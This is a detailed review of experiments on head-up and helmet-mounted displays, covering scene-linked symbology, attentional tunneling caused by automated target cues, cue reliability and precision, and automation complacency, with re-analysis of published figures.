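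The group then tested which difference between the HUD and the world led people to treat them as separate. In *Modelling Attentional Effects with Head-Up Displays*, McCann, Lynch and colleagues (1993) ran the same task with 48 students, sometimes drawing both layers in one color and sometimes freezing the runway so that nothing moved. Matching the colors had no reliable effect. Freezing the runway cut the delay in switching from the runway to the HUD from 70 milliseconds to 10. The delay in the other direction fell from 110 to 76, a drop small enough to be chance (p > .10).

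McCann and colleagues inferred that a HUD holds attention, making it easier to keep attending to than to ignore. The error rates were consistent with this, since a contradictory shape on the HUD led students to make more mistakes about the runway even when they had no need to look at the HUD.

McCann and Foyle's 1995 review simplifies this experiment, reporting that removing the motion halved the penalty for switching from the HUD to the runway and calling the effect highly significant. The original figures show a 31% reduction in that direction, and a reduction of about half only when both directions are combined. The discrepancy matters because a pilot has to switch from the symbols to the runway when a jet appears, and because the group proposed removing the difference in motion as a remedy.

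### Symbols drawn into the scene

That remedy is scene-linked symbology. The display draws each symbol as if it were a solid object in the world, so the symbol grows as the aircraft approaches and moves past as the aircraft goes by. Foyle, McCann and Shelden (1995) describe three forms in *Attentional Issues with Superimposed Symbology*. The display can outline something real, such as the edges of a runway. It can add an object that isn't there, such as a virtual traffic light where a taxiway crosses a runway. Or it can show an instrument reading on a virtual billboard beside the route. All three require an accurate map of the area and an accurate fix on the aircraft's position.

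Fourteen men flew the pyramid course with five versions of the display. Four versions showed altitude, either as digits or as a clock face with a pointer, and either at a fixed place on the screen or on a series of gauges planted along the path. The fifth did not show altitude. All four altitude displays improved altitude control by about the same amount. The men followed the path slightly worse with the fixed displays than with none (p = .055), and better with the gauges along the path than with none (p = .035). Digits and clock faces produced similar results, so the problem with the fixed digits was not just that digits are hard to read.

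So scene-linking removed the penalty and produced a gain that nobody had predicted. The group ran two more experiments to investigate the gain. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997), in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, tested whether the gauges had simply served as extra path markers. One group of ten men saw gauges that never moved, another saw gauges that showed compass heading, and a third saw gauges that showed altitude. Only the altitude gauges improved path following. Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998), in *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, moved the gauges off the path, either by 100 feet or by a distance that varied between 50 and 150 feet. Fourteen students followed the path equally well with the gauges on or off it, and better in both cases than with a fixed gauge.

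Levy and colleagues took this as support for the object theory, reasoning that people can attend to both the gauges and the ground because the two belong to the same group. They left open whether people read the gauge and the path at once, switch between them faster, or combine the two tasks into one.

The 2001 experiment suggests another explanation. There, too, people followed the path better with an altitude display than without one, and that display was a set of ordinary digits fixed in the upper left corner of the screen. The object theory doesn't explain this gain, because the digits didn't move with the ground. However, people had to move their eyes to read the digits, as they did with the gauges. Gauges scattered along the ground keep the eyes moving over the scene, and this may be much of their benefit. Recording eye movements could have separated the two explanations, but none of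 these experiments did so.

Most of the participants in the NASA experiments were students or young men without flying experience. But Wilson, Hooey and colleagues (2002), in *Comparing Pilots' Taxi Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, had 27 pilots taxi a simulated Boeing 737 around Dallas-Fort Worth airport in poor visibility. One HUD gave steering commands through a circle that the pilot had to keep centered inside another. A scene-linked HUD lined the route with virtual cones and marked its centerline. A hybrid had both the cones and the circles.

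| | Steering circles | Scene-linked cones | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi speed | 14.7 knots | 17.3 knots | 17.4 knots |
| Error from the centerline | 5.7 feet | 4.9 feet | 4.2 feet |
| "Looked at the HUD when I should have looked outside" (1 = never, 7 = always) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The last row paraphrases the question the pilots answered, and their answers are opinions about where they had looked. The cones also showed the route ahead, which the circles did not, so the comparison isn't only about how the symbols moved. The hybrid display is a useful check on the object theory because it kept the steering circle, which was not part of the scene. Pilots steered most accurately with the hybrid and did not report more staring at the HUD. A fixed symbol evidently does little harm when the pilot also has good guidance in the scene. However, a University of Illinois doctoral thesis, *Conformal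 Flight Path Symbology for Head-Up Displays* (1998), reports promising signs of divided attention with symbols tied to the ground, but little evidence of it with guidance that floats in the air.

None of these experiments tested whether people notice something unexpected. In every experiment with scene-linked symbols, people had to see a path or taxiway that they were already following. An airliner that strays onto the runway is not in the map the display uses to draw its symbols, so the display does not mark it with an outline or a billboard. Target cues that move with their target have the same limitation, since a box that follows a van does not mark the ambulance beside it.

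Scene-linking could help pilots notice an unmarked object only indirectly, by keeping their attention on the world in general. McCann and Foyle expected that pilots using the taxi display would remain aware of other traffic, including aircraft that strayed into their path, but they did not report testing this. Shelden's results give reason to doubt it, because people got nothing from the gauges that were irrelevant to the task, even though those gauges were as much a part of the scene they were attending to as the altitude gauges.

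### Aiming a helmet display

On a helmet display, symbols may also move with the wearer's head, which is another cue that can distinguish them from the outside scene. Herdman (2000), in *Assessment of Helmet-Mounted HUD Symbology Referencing Systems*, tested the effect of this cue with six Canadian military helicopter pilots in a simulator. While they flew, colored circles appeared around two of three readouts, and the pilots reported whether the colors matched. If symbols that move with the head form their own layer, pilots attending to that layer should have judged the colors faster, but they did not. Herdman still argued for a separate layer because pilots made fewer errors when the readouts moved with the head and the two circles were close together, but that pattern was not statistically significant (p = .08). With only six pilots, the experiment could have missed a real effect or produced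 a false one.

The pilots did fly better with some of these symbols. When they moved the helicopter sideways, they held altitude and heading more accurately if the displayed altitude stayed in view as they turned their heads. Fixing every symbol to the outside scene would have removed that advantage.

A recent experiment is larger and has clearer results, though they concern a different question. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task With a Head Mounted Display* (2024), Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues put 18 Dutch military pilots in a fighter simulator inside a projection dome. The dome was uniformly gray, as if the aircraft were in cloud, and only a green horizon line showed which way was up. The pilots used a stick to keep the wings level while a disturbance kept rolling the aircraft. At the same time, they moved their heads to keep a wandering green cross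 inside a circle that moved with the head.

The circle was either 30 degrees across, the full width of the simulated helmet display, or 1.5 degrees, about the precision that aiming a weapon requires. Some runs had no circle and no aiming. Each run lasted 132 seconds, and in the middle the disturbance pushed the aircraft steadily to one side for 12 seconds, gently enough that a pilot in a real aircraft would probably not have felt it.

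| | No aiming | Large circle | Small circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way stick movements per minute, outside the steady push | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Largest roll during the steady push | 11.4° | 14.3° | 17.9° |
| Pilots who moved the stick the wrong way during the push | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Aiming made the pilots worse at keeping the wings level, more so with the small circle than with the large one. The large circle had this effect even though aiming with it was so easy that the cross never left it. For the largest roll during the steady push, only the difference between the small circle and no aiming was statistically reliable.

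The design suggests that the aiming, rather than the overlay, took the pilots' attention. The horizon line was an overlay too, but it appeared on every run, and the runs differed only in whether the pilots had a second task and how precise it was. There was also no outside scene for the symbols to compete with. Van der Burg and colleagues describe the result as attentional tunneling caused by aiming, on top of any that the symbols alone cause. The experiment can't show that the helmet display caused the tunneling, because it had no comparison in which pilots did equally demanding aiming without one or read the horizon from an instrument panel.

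It is also not clear that the pilots tunneled, in the sense of keeping their attention on the target too long. They were told to treat the two tasks as equally important, and they estimated that they gave the small circle about 60% of their attention and the large one a little under half. When the disturbance got stronger, their aiming with the small circle became less accurate, and they said the steady push had drawn them back to the horizon. They were sharing attention between two tasks and doing both less well. In a real aircraft that might still be too much attention on the target, because a pilot who loses track of which way is up can crash.

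Confusion about direction, rather than neglect, may explain some of the wrong-way movements. The pilots moved their heads with the target but had to move the stick against the roll, and Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that this conflict confused them. A wrong-way movement also makes the roll larger, so the 17.9 degrees doesn't reflect only a delay in noticing.

To test the effect of clutter, the experimenters scattered about 54 extra crosses over the display on half the runs. The crosses resembled the target in color, size and brightness. Half moved with the head and half stayed fixed to the aircraft. The pilots found them irritating, particularly when aiming, but the crosses had no significant effect on roll, wrong-way movements or aiming.

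Van der Burg and colleagues had expected clutter to hurt performance and offer two possible reasons why it didn't. The target moved unlike anything around it, which may have made it easy to follow. Or the clutter may have forced the pilots to keep their eyes on the target and watch the horizon with their peripheral vision. The horizon line was also easy to see, because it ran across the whole dome, well beyond the crosses. Clutter was Long's explanation for pilots' slow response to an airliner on the runway. This experiment doesn't contradict that explanation, because the gray dome had nothing in it for the clutter to hide.

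## The hidden nuclear device experiment

In 1998 Yeh and colleagues tested what happens when a machine finds the target, which none had done for the Dutch pilots. They asked people to search hilly terrain for military objects, with an arrow pointing toward some of them, and occasionally hid a nuclear device nearby. People reported the device on 72% of trials when it was near a soldier with no cue, but on only 53% when it was near a tank with one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is much less certain, partly because each trial ended once the person had reported a single object.

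### Searching the hills

Sixteen people took part. Eight were graduate students or staff at the University of Illinois, and the other eight came from the university's officer training corps and the Army National Guard. Each sat in the middle of a room about three meters square, with still pictures of hilly country projected on three of its walls.

The experiment simulated a helmet display. Participants wore glasses that tracked their heads, and a computer projected green symbols onto the walls. The symbols appeared within a window 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high that moved with the head. Participants could still see the terrain outside the window. The symbols and the terrain were at the same distance, so participants did not have to refocus between them.

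The participants played scouts who had to find objects and report where they were. They did not know which object a trial would contain.

| Object | Share of trials | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 30% | Always |
| Soldier | 30% | Never |
| Land mine | 30% | Half the time |
| Nuclear device | 10% | Never |

Tanks, soldiers and mines appeared one at a time. The nuclear device always appeared with a tank or a soldier, within 15 degrees of it.

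The cue was an arrow that pointed toward the object and turned into a reticle once the object came into view. For half the participants, the cue was screen-referenced: the arrow and reticle both appeared at the same fixed place low in the window, so the reticle indicated only that the object was somewhere in view. For the other half, it was world-referenced, and the reticle appeared on the object. The cue was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't test how people respond to an unreliable one.

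When participants found an object, they pressed a button. If it was a tank or a soldier, they classified it as friend or foe with a second press, based on whether it faced left or right. They then read out the object's compass heading, the walls went dark and the next trial began. During the search, participants also had to watch a bar at the edge of the window and press another button whenever it passed a mark, supposedly to jam an enemy radar.

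Yeh and colleagues made the device noticeable in several ways. It stood out from the background more than the other objects did, the instructions gave it priority, and everyone had a chance to find one during practice. The experimenters also put it where people were likely to look on their way to the other object. If a tank was in the middle of the left wall, for example, the device would be to the right of the tank, so that someone turning from the middle wall would pass the device first. Yeh and colleagues call the device "unexpected", but it was only rare, whereas pilots had no reason to expect the airliner on the runway.

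Each block of 20 trials contained two devices. The cue appeared on half of all trials, and the numbers are consistent only if one device came with a tank and the other with a soldier. Participants took a memory test after every block, and the analysis of those tests covers 159 results, or about ten blocks per person. So each person probably had ten chances to find a device near a tank and ten near a soldier. If so, the drop from 72% to 53% amounts to about two devices per person.

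### What people gained and lost with the cue

The mines provide the best measure of the benefit, because the same kind of object appeared both with and without a cue. People found the cued mines much faster, F(1,12) = 194.27. Yeh and colleagues show the average times only in a graph, but the saving can be worked out from the sum of squares in their appendix, which is 2,403.61. The analysis used 192 averages, half with a cue and half without. With two equal halves, the sum of squares is 192/4 times the square of the difference between them, so

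difference = √(2,403.61 / 48) ≈ 7.1 seconds.

The cue didn't reliably change how many mines people found (p = .17), so all of the measurable benefit was speed.

Cues saved time partly because people stopped searching the walls in their usual order. Without a cue, they tended to start at the middle wall and turn right, so they took longest to find objects on the left. When a mine had a cue, the wall it was on no longer affected how long it took to find. People went straight to the mine and skipped the sweep, during which they might have come across something else.

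Reports of the device dropped by 19 percentage points, from 72% to 53%, F(1,12) = 15.51, p = .002. This implies a standard error of about five points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 to 30 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reports dropped, but it doesn't estimate the size of the drop precisely. Elsewhere in the report, Yeh and colleagues put the overall detection rate for the device at 67%, which doesn't match the average of the two rates, and they don't explain the difference.

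Military training made no difference to how many of these objects people found. The soldiers searched as they had been taught, checking the ground in front of hills before the valleys, but the experimenters hadn't placed the objects as an army would. Civilians found cued targets faster than the soldiers did.

Participants did the bar task equally well with and without a cue. If the cue had drawn their attention to the symbols in general, they might have done better with the cue. Yeh and colleagues warn that the task may have been too easy to show any effect. Still, the result suggests that the tank, rather than the display as a whole, competed with the device for attention.

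The tank might have competed with the device even without a cue. Tanks differed from soldiers in appearance as well as cueing, and Yeh and colleagues warned that any difference in how people found the two could come from their appearance. The same problem affects the comparison of devices. If a tank on a hillside is easier to see than a soldier, people will more often see the tank first and report it instead of the device, with or without an arrow. The experiment included no uncued tanks, so it can't show how much of the drop would have remained without the cue.

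Comparing devices placed beside cued mines with devices placed beside uncued ones could have solved this problem. Half of the mines had cues, and the mines looked the same with or without them, so the comparison would have been fair. However, the experimenters never placed a device beside a mine.

### Conformal symbols and a hand-held display

Yeh and colleagues concluded that conformal, or world-referenced, symbols partly protected people from missing the device, and reported that people using them detected devices 17% more often. The evidence is weak. Across all the objects, the type of display had no reliable effect on detection (p = .40). For the device, the difference just reached significance when it was near a soldier (p = .05), but not when it was near a tank. Only eight people used each display.

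The soldier trials also can't show whether a display protects people from the effects of a cue, because those trials had no cue. The displays differed on them only in whether compass headings appeared on a fixed scale or along the true horizon. Yeh and colleagues recognized this and suggested that symbols tied to the terrain fuse the display and the world, so that people attend to both. The NASA group made a similar argument for scene-linked symbols. But to show that conformal drawing reduces the harm from a cue, Yeh and colleagues needed a smaller drop in detection from soldier trials to tank trials with the conformal display. They found no reliable interaction between display and target type (p = .35).

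Conformal drawing also made people less accurate at telling friend from foe (p = .05) and slower to report headings (p = .03). Headings took longer because someone looking down at an object had to look up again to read the scale on the horizon. Yeh and colleagues couldn't explain the drop in accuracy. People had the same trouble with soldiers, which never had a reticle, so even if the reticle hid which way a tank was facing, that wouldn't fully explain the errors.

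A 1999 paper in *Human Factors* by the same three researchers reports two experiments. The first compares world-referenced and screen-referenced displays. It appears to use the same task as the 1998 experiment and reaches the same conclusions, so it is probably that experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. In the second, participants used either a world-referenced helmet display or a hand-held one. The cue again helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from the unexpected ones, but the second effect was smaller with the hand-held display.

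The hand-held result has at least three possible explanations. A hand-held display puts no symbols over the terrain, so it can't obscure anything there. It also makes people look up and search for the object themselves, which may keep the cue from holding their attention. And it is slower to use, which leaves more time to notice the device.

Warden and colleagues later favored the first explanation. Their summary of these experiments reports that people did better with cues on a helmet display than with similar cues on a head-down display, but that the overlay disrupted the detection of small uncued targets. They call this "overlay clutter" and describe the harm as smaller than the benefit. Clutter may explain the difference between the helmet and hand-held displays. It explains the 1998 drop less convincingly, because people in that experiment had a window of green symbols in front of them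 on every trial and the cue added only an arrow or a reticle.

### A race between two searches

The third explanation, that people with a faster cue have less time to notice the device, also applies to the 1998 experiment. Participants could report only one object per trial, so someone who found and reported the tank first was scored as missing the device, even if another two seconds of looking would have revealed it. Anything that helped people find the tank sooner would therefore lower the score for the device, even if they searched for the device just as well.

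A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. It is an illustration, and Yeh and colleagues did not make it. Suppose that a person searches for the routine target and the device at the same time and reports whichever turns up first. Suppose also that each search is exponential, meaning that the chance of finding the object in the next second stays the same however long the search has lasted. If d is the rate at which people find the device and r the rate at which they find the routine target, then

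chance of reporting the device = d / (d + r)

and the odds of reporting the device are d/r. Beside an uncued soldier, those odds were 0.72/0.28, or 2.57. Beside a cued tank, they were 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. The first figure is 2.3 times the second. So if d stays the same, a cue that makes people 2.3 times as fast at finding the routine target explains the whole drop without any narrowing of attention.

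To put this in seconds, suppose that people would need an average of five seconds to find the device if nothing else were there.

| | Near an uncued soldier | Near a cued tank |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the soldier or tank when it is alone | 12.9 s | 5.6 s |
| Trials on which people find the device first | 72% | 53% |
| Average time to find the device, when they find it first | 3.6 s | 2.7 s |

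A 2.3-fold improvement is realistic. Yeh and colleagues report that detection took 5 to 15 seconds. If the averages for mines were in that range and the cue saved 7.1 seconds, it made people 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast. The arrow that Warden and colleagues tested on a HoloLens made people 2.1 times as fast.

The race also predicts the last row of the table. People should miss more devices near a cued tank but be quicker to report the ones they do find. A device counts only if a person finds it before the tank, so a faster search for the tank excludes the slower device finds. Yeh and colleagues found that people reported devices faster on cued trials, F(1,12) = 37.86, p = .0001.

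The same reasoning weakens another conclusion in the report. Yeh and colleagues found that people detected 98% of tanks and soldiers but far fewer devices, and attributed the gap to expectancy. But the tanks and soldiers in that comparison appeared alone on the walls, while every device appeared with another target. If the device were as easy to find as the other target, people would report it only half the time. They reported it more often than that even when the other target was a cued tank, so the device's high contrast and priority probably did help them.

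### Checking the race against the response times

The response times differ in the direction expected from the race, but not by the expected amount. In the table, people take 12.9 seconds to find a lone soldier and 3.6 seconds to find a device near a soldier, a gap of 9.3 seconds. The gap between devices near soldiers and devices near tanks is only about one second. The first gap should be nearly ten times the second, whatever average time we assume for the device. A fixed time for pressing the button would not change this, because it would add equally to every figure.

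Yeh and colleagues report the averages for these gaps only in a graph, but their F values, 12.92 for the first gap and 37.86 for the second, suggest a different pattern. If the first gap were ten times as large as the second, it would have to vary about 17 times as much from person to person to produce these F values, which is hard to believe. The cue must have made people faster at finding the device by more than the simple race allows.

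This is probably because the arrow led people to the device as well. The device was within 15 degrees of the tank, so someone who followed the arrow ended up looking at the part of the wall where the device was. Yeh and colleagues explain the quick reports the same way, and add that the device's size and shape may have helped people pick it out once they were looking there.

This is a problem for the simple race, which depends on the assumption that the cue did not affect the search for the device. If the cue made people twice as fast at finding the device, it would have to make them 4.6 times as fast at finding the tank to produce the same drop. If it sped up both searches equally, the odds would not change, and something else would have to explain the missed devices.

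A more realistic version has two stages. People first turn to the right area, which the arrow helps them do quickly, and then the race between the two objects begins. The cue could still produce the whole drop if people, once there, picked out a cued tank 2.3 times as fast as an uncued soldier. Nobody measured that ratio, and the time saved on mines doesn't show it because it includes the time people spent turning.

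Comparing the two displays partly tests the race explanation. With the conformal display, the reticle was on the tank and should have ended the search for it almost at once. With the other display, people knew only that the tank was in view and still had to pick it out. If there was a race within the area, people should have missed more devices with the conformal display. If anything, they missed fewer, but with eight people per display and no reliable difference near tanks, this is only slight evidence against the race.

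The placement of the device is better evidence for narrowed attention. People following an arrow from the middle wall should have passed the device before they reached the tank, yet they failed to report it 47% of the time. The most plausible explanation for missing such a conspicuous, high-priority object so often is that people were paying less attention to what they passed on the way to the cue.

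The people who missed the device may instead never have seen it clearly. The glasses tracked their heads but not their eyes, and people see little detail while their eyes are moving quickly. Someone who turns from one wall to another and stops at a reticle may pass a device without ever getting a clear image of it. The cue would still have caused the miss, but by making people turn their heads faster rather than by keeping their attention on the tank.

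Yeh and colleagues had some of the data needed to investigate this. Their computer recorded how often targets came within 60, 40 and 15 degrees of where the head was pointing, and for how long. They used these records to explain how people found tanks, soldiers and mines, but did not report a comparable analysis of missed devices. If the missed devices had been near the middle of people's view for just as long on cued trials as on uncued ones, that would be strong evidence against the race explanation.

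### Stopping as a failure in its own right

Even if the race explains the whole result, the cue may still be dangerous. A scout who radios in a tank's position has usually stopped searching that hillside, and a gunner who decides to fire at the tank certainly has. They then miss the missile launcher or ambulance beside it for the same reason people missed the device in the experiment. The drop from 72% to 53% matters to someone deciding whether to put cues on a weapon sight, even if people stopped searching early rather than tunneled.

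The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If people stop searching early, requiring them to scan the surrounding area before they confirm a target should prevent most of the misses. If the cue narrows their attention, they may scan the area and still miss the device, so a designer would do better to change the cue. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by leaving the scene visible after the first report and asking whether anything else is there, or by making people with a cue look for as long as people without one before they answer.

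The participants' decision to stop searching may have been reasonable. In a typical block, a person found six tanks with no device nearby and one with a device. When there was a device, people reported the tank first 47% of the time. So when someone had just found a tank and seen nothing else, the chance that a device was still waiting was 0.47 out of 6.47, or about 7%. Participants knew that the device took precedence, but Yeh and colleagues do not describe any penalty for missing it. With about 200 trials to complete in two and a half hours, many people would accept a 7% risk.

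On Wickens's definition, whether the participants tunneled depends on the consequences of a miss. A 7% chance of a real nuclear device would justify a long search, because missing it would be catastrophic. In the experiment the device was only a picture, and as far as the report shows, nothing happened to participants who missed it. The instruction to put the device first was meant to make up for this, but it's hard to know how seriously people took it after two hours in the room. Later experiments have repeated the instruction with other hidden objects, and some have found no significant drop.

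## Cue reliability, cue precision and where the cue is shown

The arrow in the nuclear device experiment was never wrong, so participants had no reason to doubt it. Real detection software makes mistakes, and someone who knows this may check what it marks and look around more. If so, an imperfect cue should cause less tunneling than a perfect one.

### A cue that was right three times in four

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel search for camouflaged targets in terrain seen from a simulated unmanned aircraft. Half steered the aircraft, and the other half watched a flight that someone else had steered. All also did a terrain association task, in which they matched features on the ground to a map. Automated cues marked some of the targets and were correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

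Cues helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, as in 1998. But people found an unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were only 75% reliable, so the less reliable cue caused less tunneling, at least as measured by missed targets.

The most likely reason is that people who doubted the cue spent more time looking elsewhere. They may also have taken longer to check the marked object, which alone would raise detection if each trial ended with the first report. In the simple race model of the nuclear device experiment, taking a third longer to find and report the tank raises reports of the device from 53% to 60%, even if people don't search more widely.

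Yeh and Wickens also varied how realistic the terrain looked, because people might trust a display more if it resembles the real world. Neither realism nor steering had a direct effect on trust. In the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) attributed the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the scene. Steering took up attention, which changed how people performed when the cues were unreliable. With only eight people steering and eight watching, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of steering on trust.

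The finding about workload fits other research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. An operator who is also flying the aircraft may know that the cue is often wrong but not have time to check it.

### Two kinds of error

A figure such as "75% reliable" doesn't show which mistakes the machine makes. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates misses from false alarms. A miss is a failure to report a target that is there, and a false alarm is a report of a target that isn't. Correctly reporting a target is a hit. How often each occurs depends on the observer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the observer, human or machine, can tell targets from everything else. The threshold is how much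 evidence the observer needs before reporting a target.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An observer who is guessing has a d′ of zero. Lowering the threshold raises both rates together and leaves d′ about the same.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a small traffic map. An automated alert warned them when it predicted that another aircraft would pass too close. The alert had a higher threshold in the first experiment than in the second.

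| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 of 46 conflicts (78%) | 42 of 46 conflicts (91%) |
| False alarms | 10 of 34 safe passes (29%) | 16 of 34 safe passes (47%) |
| Correct overall | 60 of 80 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| d′ | 0.78 + 0.54 = 1.32 | 1.36 + 0.07 = 1.43 |

Both alerts were 75% reliable and almost equally sensitive, but the first missed ten conflicts and the second, which had a lower threshold, missed four. Pilots were less inclined to act on the second alert, yet they did better at the joystick task when using it. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that an alert prone to misses does more harm than one prone to false alarms. The two alerts were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the results.

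They explain the result by distinguishing compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) point out in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* that target recognition software can vary in reliability and threshold just as alarms can. A person complies with a target box by treating the marked object as a target, and relies on it by treating the unmarked ground as empty.

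The two kinds of error should therefore affect tunneling differently. Software that often misses targets gives people a reason to search the unmarked ground, where the priority target is. Software that often boxes farm lorries gives them a reason to inspect each box more carefully, which could keep their attention there longer. A cue that points to the wrong place while the real target is elsewhere makes both errors at once. It would be risky to conclude from the unmanned aircraft experiment that every 75% reliable cue makes people look around more.

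The same measures apply to the person. Reports of the nuclear device fell from 72% to 53%. If people had also reported a device that wasn't there on 5% of trials in both cases, their d′ would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.7, meaning they had become worse at telling a device from the terrain. If their false reports had instead fallen from 5% to 1.6%, d′ would have stayed the same, and people would only have become more reluctant to say "device". Hit rates alone can't separate these two explanations. A cue can also appear to help people find routine targets when it has only made them readier to say "target", and a rise in false alarms would reveal this.

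The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare the targets are. More than half of the aircraft in the cockpit experiment were on a conflicting path, so 42 of the 58 alerts were correct even with the lower threshold. If only one aircraft in 20 had been on a conflicting path, the same alert would have been correct about 9% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems more than half of the alarms may be false. Target recognition software that searches mostly empty country has the same problem, and people who see nine false boxes for every real one may start to ignore them all.

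### Cues that point near the target

A cue can also be right about the presence of a target but vague about its position. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments on this kind of imprecision and also compares a helmet display with a hand-held one. An earlier conference paper, *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), appears to describe the same two experiments, so this report counts the two papers as one. Participants looked for targets hidden in terrain, identified them and gave their compass direction, while also monitoring something on the display.

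Cues improved detection overall, and people did only slightly worse when the cue was off by more than 7.5 degrees (a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length).

The search model from the HoloLens experiment may explain why small errors have so little effect. Suppose 40 objects are spread evenly over a view 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high, and a person searches only the circle in which the target must lie. The search time is then a + nT/2, where n is now the number of objects inside the circle. The constants come from a different task, so the figures are only illustrative.

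| Largest error of the cue | Objects to search | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5° | 2 | 4.9 s |
| 15° | 8 | 5.8 s |
| 22.5° | 18 | 7.2 s |
| No cue | 40 | 10.4 s |

In this model, the number of objects to search grows with the square of the cue's error, so a cue that is off by up to 7.5 degrees is almost as fast as a perfect one, and even at 15 degrees it keeps more than four fifths of the time saving. An imprecise cue also makes people look at more of the scene, though only close to the cue. In the 1998 experiment, the nuclear device was always within 15 degrees of the other object, so a person searching a circle of that size would have had to look at much of the ground where the device might be.

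### On the helmet or in the hand

A helmet display clutters the view of the scene, while a hand-held display makes people look down, then look back up and find the place it indicated. Yeh and colleagues call this the clutter-scan trade-off.

In the first of the 2003 experiments, with a sparse display, people did better on cued targets with the helmet display than with the hand-held one at every level of cue precision. The time saved by not looking down outweighed the effect of the clutter. The helmet display gave no benefit for uncued targets. The second experiment added information to the display and made some cues much less precise. When the helmet display showed information irrelevant to the task, people were worse at detecting targets with it than with the hand-held display. This disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

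A rough calculation shows why the helmet display might be faster with a precise cue but lose that advantage without one. Suppose that someone with a hand-held display looks down twice during a search, and that each look takes one second, including the time to refocus. The helmet display then saves two seconds per search. Suppose also that its clutter adds a small delay every time the person inspects an object in the scene. If a precise cue leaves two objects to inspect, the helmet display is faster as long as clutter adds less than a second per object. If there is no cue and the person inspects 20 objects, a delay of a tenth of a second per object cancels the saving.

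The helmet-mounted display is therefore most useful when it is sparse and its cue is precise. It loses its advantage as people have to search more of the scene themselves, which they must do for any target the system does not mark. The earlier comparison of the two displays is consistent with this, because people neglected unexpected targets less with the hand-held display.

Clutter explains the reversal better than cue precision does. In the first experiment, the same display did better regardless of cue precision, and in the second, the helmet display's disadvantage grew with the amount of data to inspect. But the experiments differed in both clutter and cue precision, so comparing them can't show that clutter alone caused the reversal. Clutter and imprecise cues may also make each other worse, because an imprecise cue leaves people with a larger area to search through the symbols.

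Some of this clutter is avoidable, since the irrelevant information in the second experiment didn't help anyone find a target. A designer who wants the cue on the helmet can remove the other symbols or move them to the hand-held display.

### After the first mistake

People can learn to distrust cues only after seeing one fail or being warned. If cues are 75% reliable, the first failure comes on average at the fourth cue, and the chance of at least one failure in the first ten is 94%. If they are 99% reliable, the first failure comes on average at the hundredth cue. By then the user has seen many correct cues, trusts them, and is less prepared for a mistake.

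In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied two ways automation can first fail after a run of correct performance. It can give wrong advice, which leads to automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which exposes complacency. Failing to mark an ambulance resembles the second type, unless the operator already knows that the software doesn't mark ambulances.

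*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk Wickens gave at NASA in 2021, compared automation to a tree: "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". The more people gain from automation when it works, the more they lose when it fails. The analogy suggests that a modest cue is safer than an excellent one. However, an earlier review, *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002), found only a weak link between an aid's reliability and how much it helped when correct or harmed when wrong. It also distinguished the harm from a first failure from the harm from later ones. A designer can't predict from a cue's reliability how careful its users will be.

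In experiments on cue precision, Yeh and colleagues report that imprecise cues made people trust the cueing less, and that this distrust widened their attention on the trials after the automation unexpectedly failed. This supports the idea that distrusting a cue reduces attentional tunneling. It also suggests that the effect of a failure depends on what people thought of the cue beforehand. Someone whose cue has been precise and correct many times in a row may treat one failure as a fluke.

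The evidence is thin, with only one first failure per participant, and it doesn't show how long the caution lasts if the cue then works well for an hour. Experience alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, since the 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Paying for a wider search

These results present designers with a tradeoff. A less reliable cue may make people look around more, but people use a cue so that they don't have to look around. The search model quantifies this tradeoff. Suppose a scene has 40 objects and a second, unmarked object of interest placed among them at random. Suppose also that people with the unreliable cue check the marked object and search the rest only if the cue is wrong.

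| Search | Average time | Chance of coming across the unmarked object |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue, stops at the marked object | 4.9 s | None |
| 75% reliable cue, searches on only if the cue is wrong | 6.3 s | 12.5% |
| No cue, stops at the first find | 10.4 s | 50% |
| Perfect cue, then looks around for another 5.5 s | 10.4 s | 49% |

The unreliable cue helps people find few additional unmarked objects here, because it is right three quarters of the time and people still stop searching at once when it is. To find many more, they would have to distrust the cue enough to keep searching even when it is right, which would use up much more of the time saved. The table is also based on the assumption that people always recognize a wrong cue. If they sometimes accept one, the unreliable cue adds false reports.

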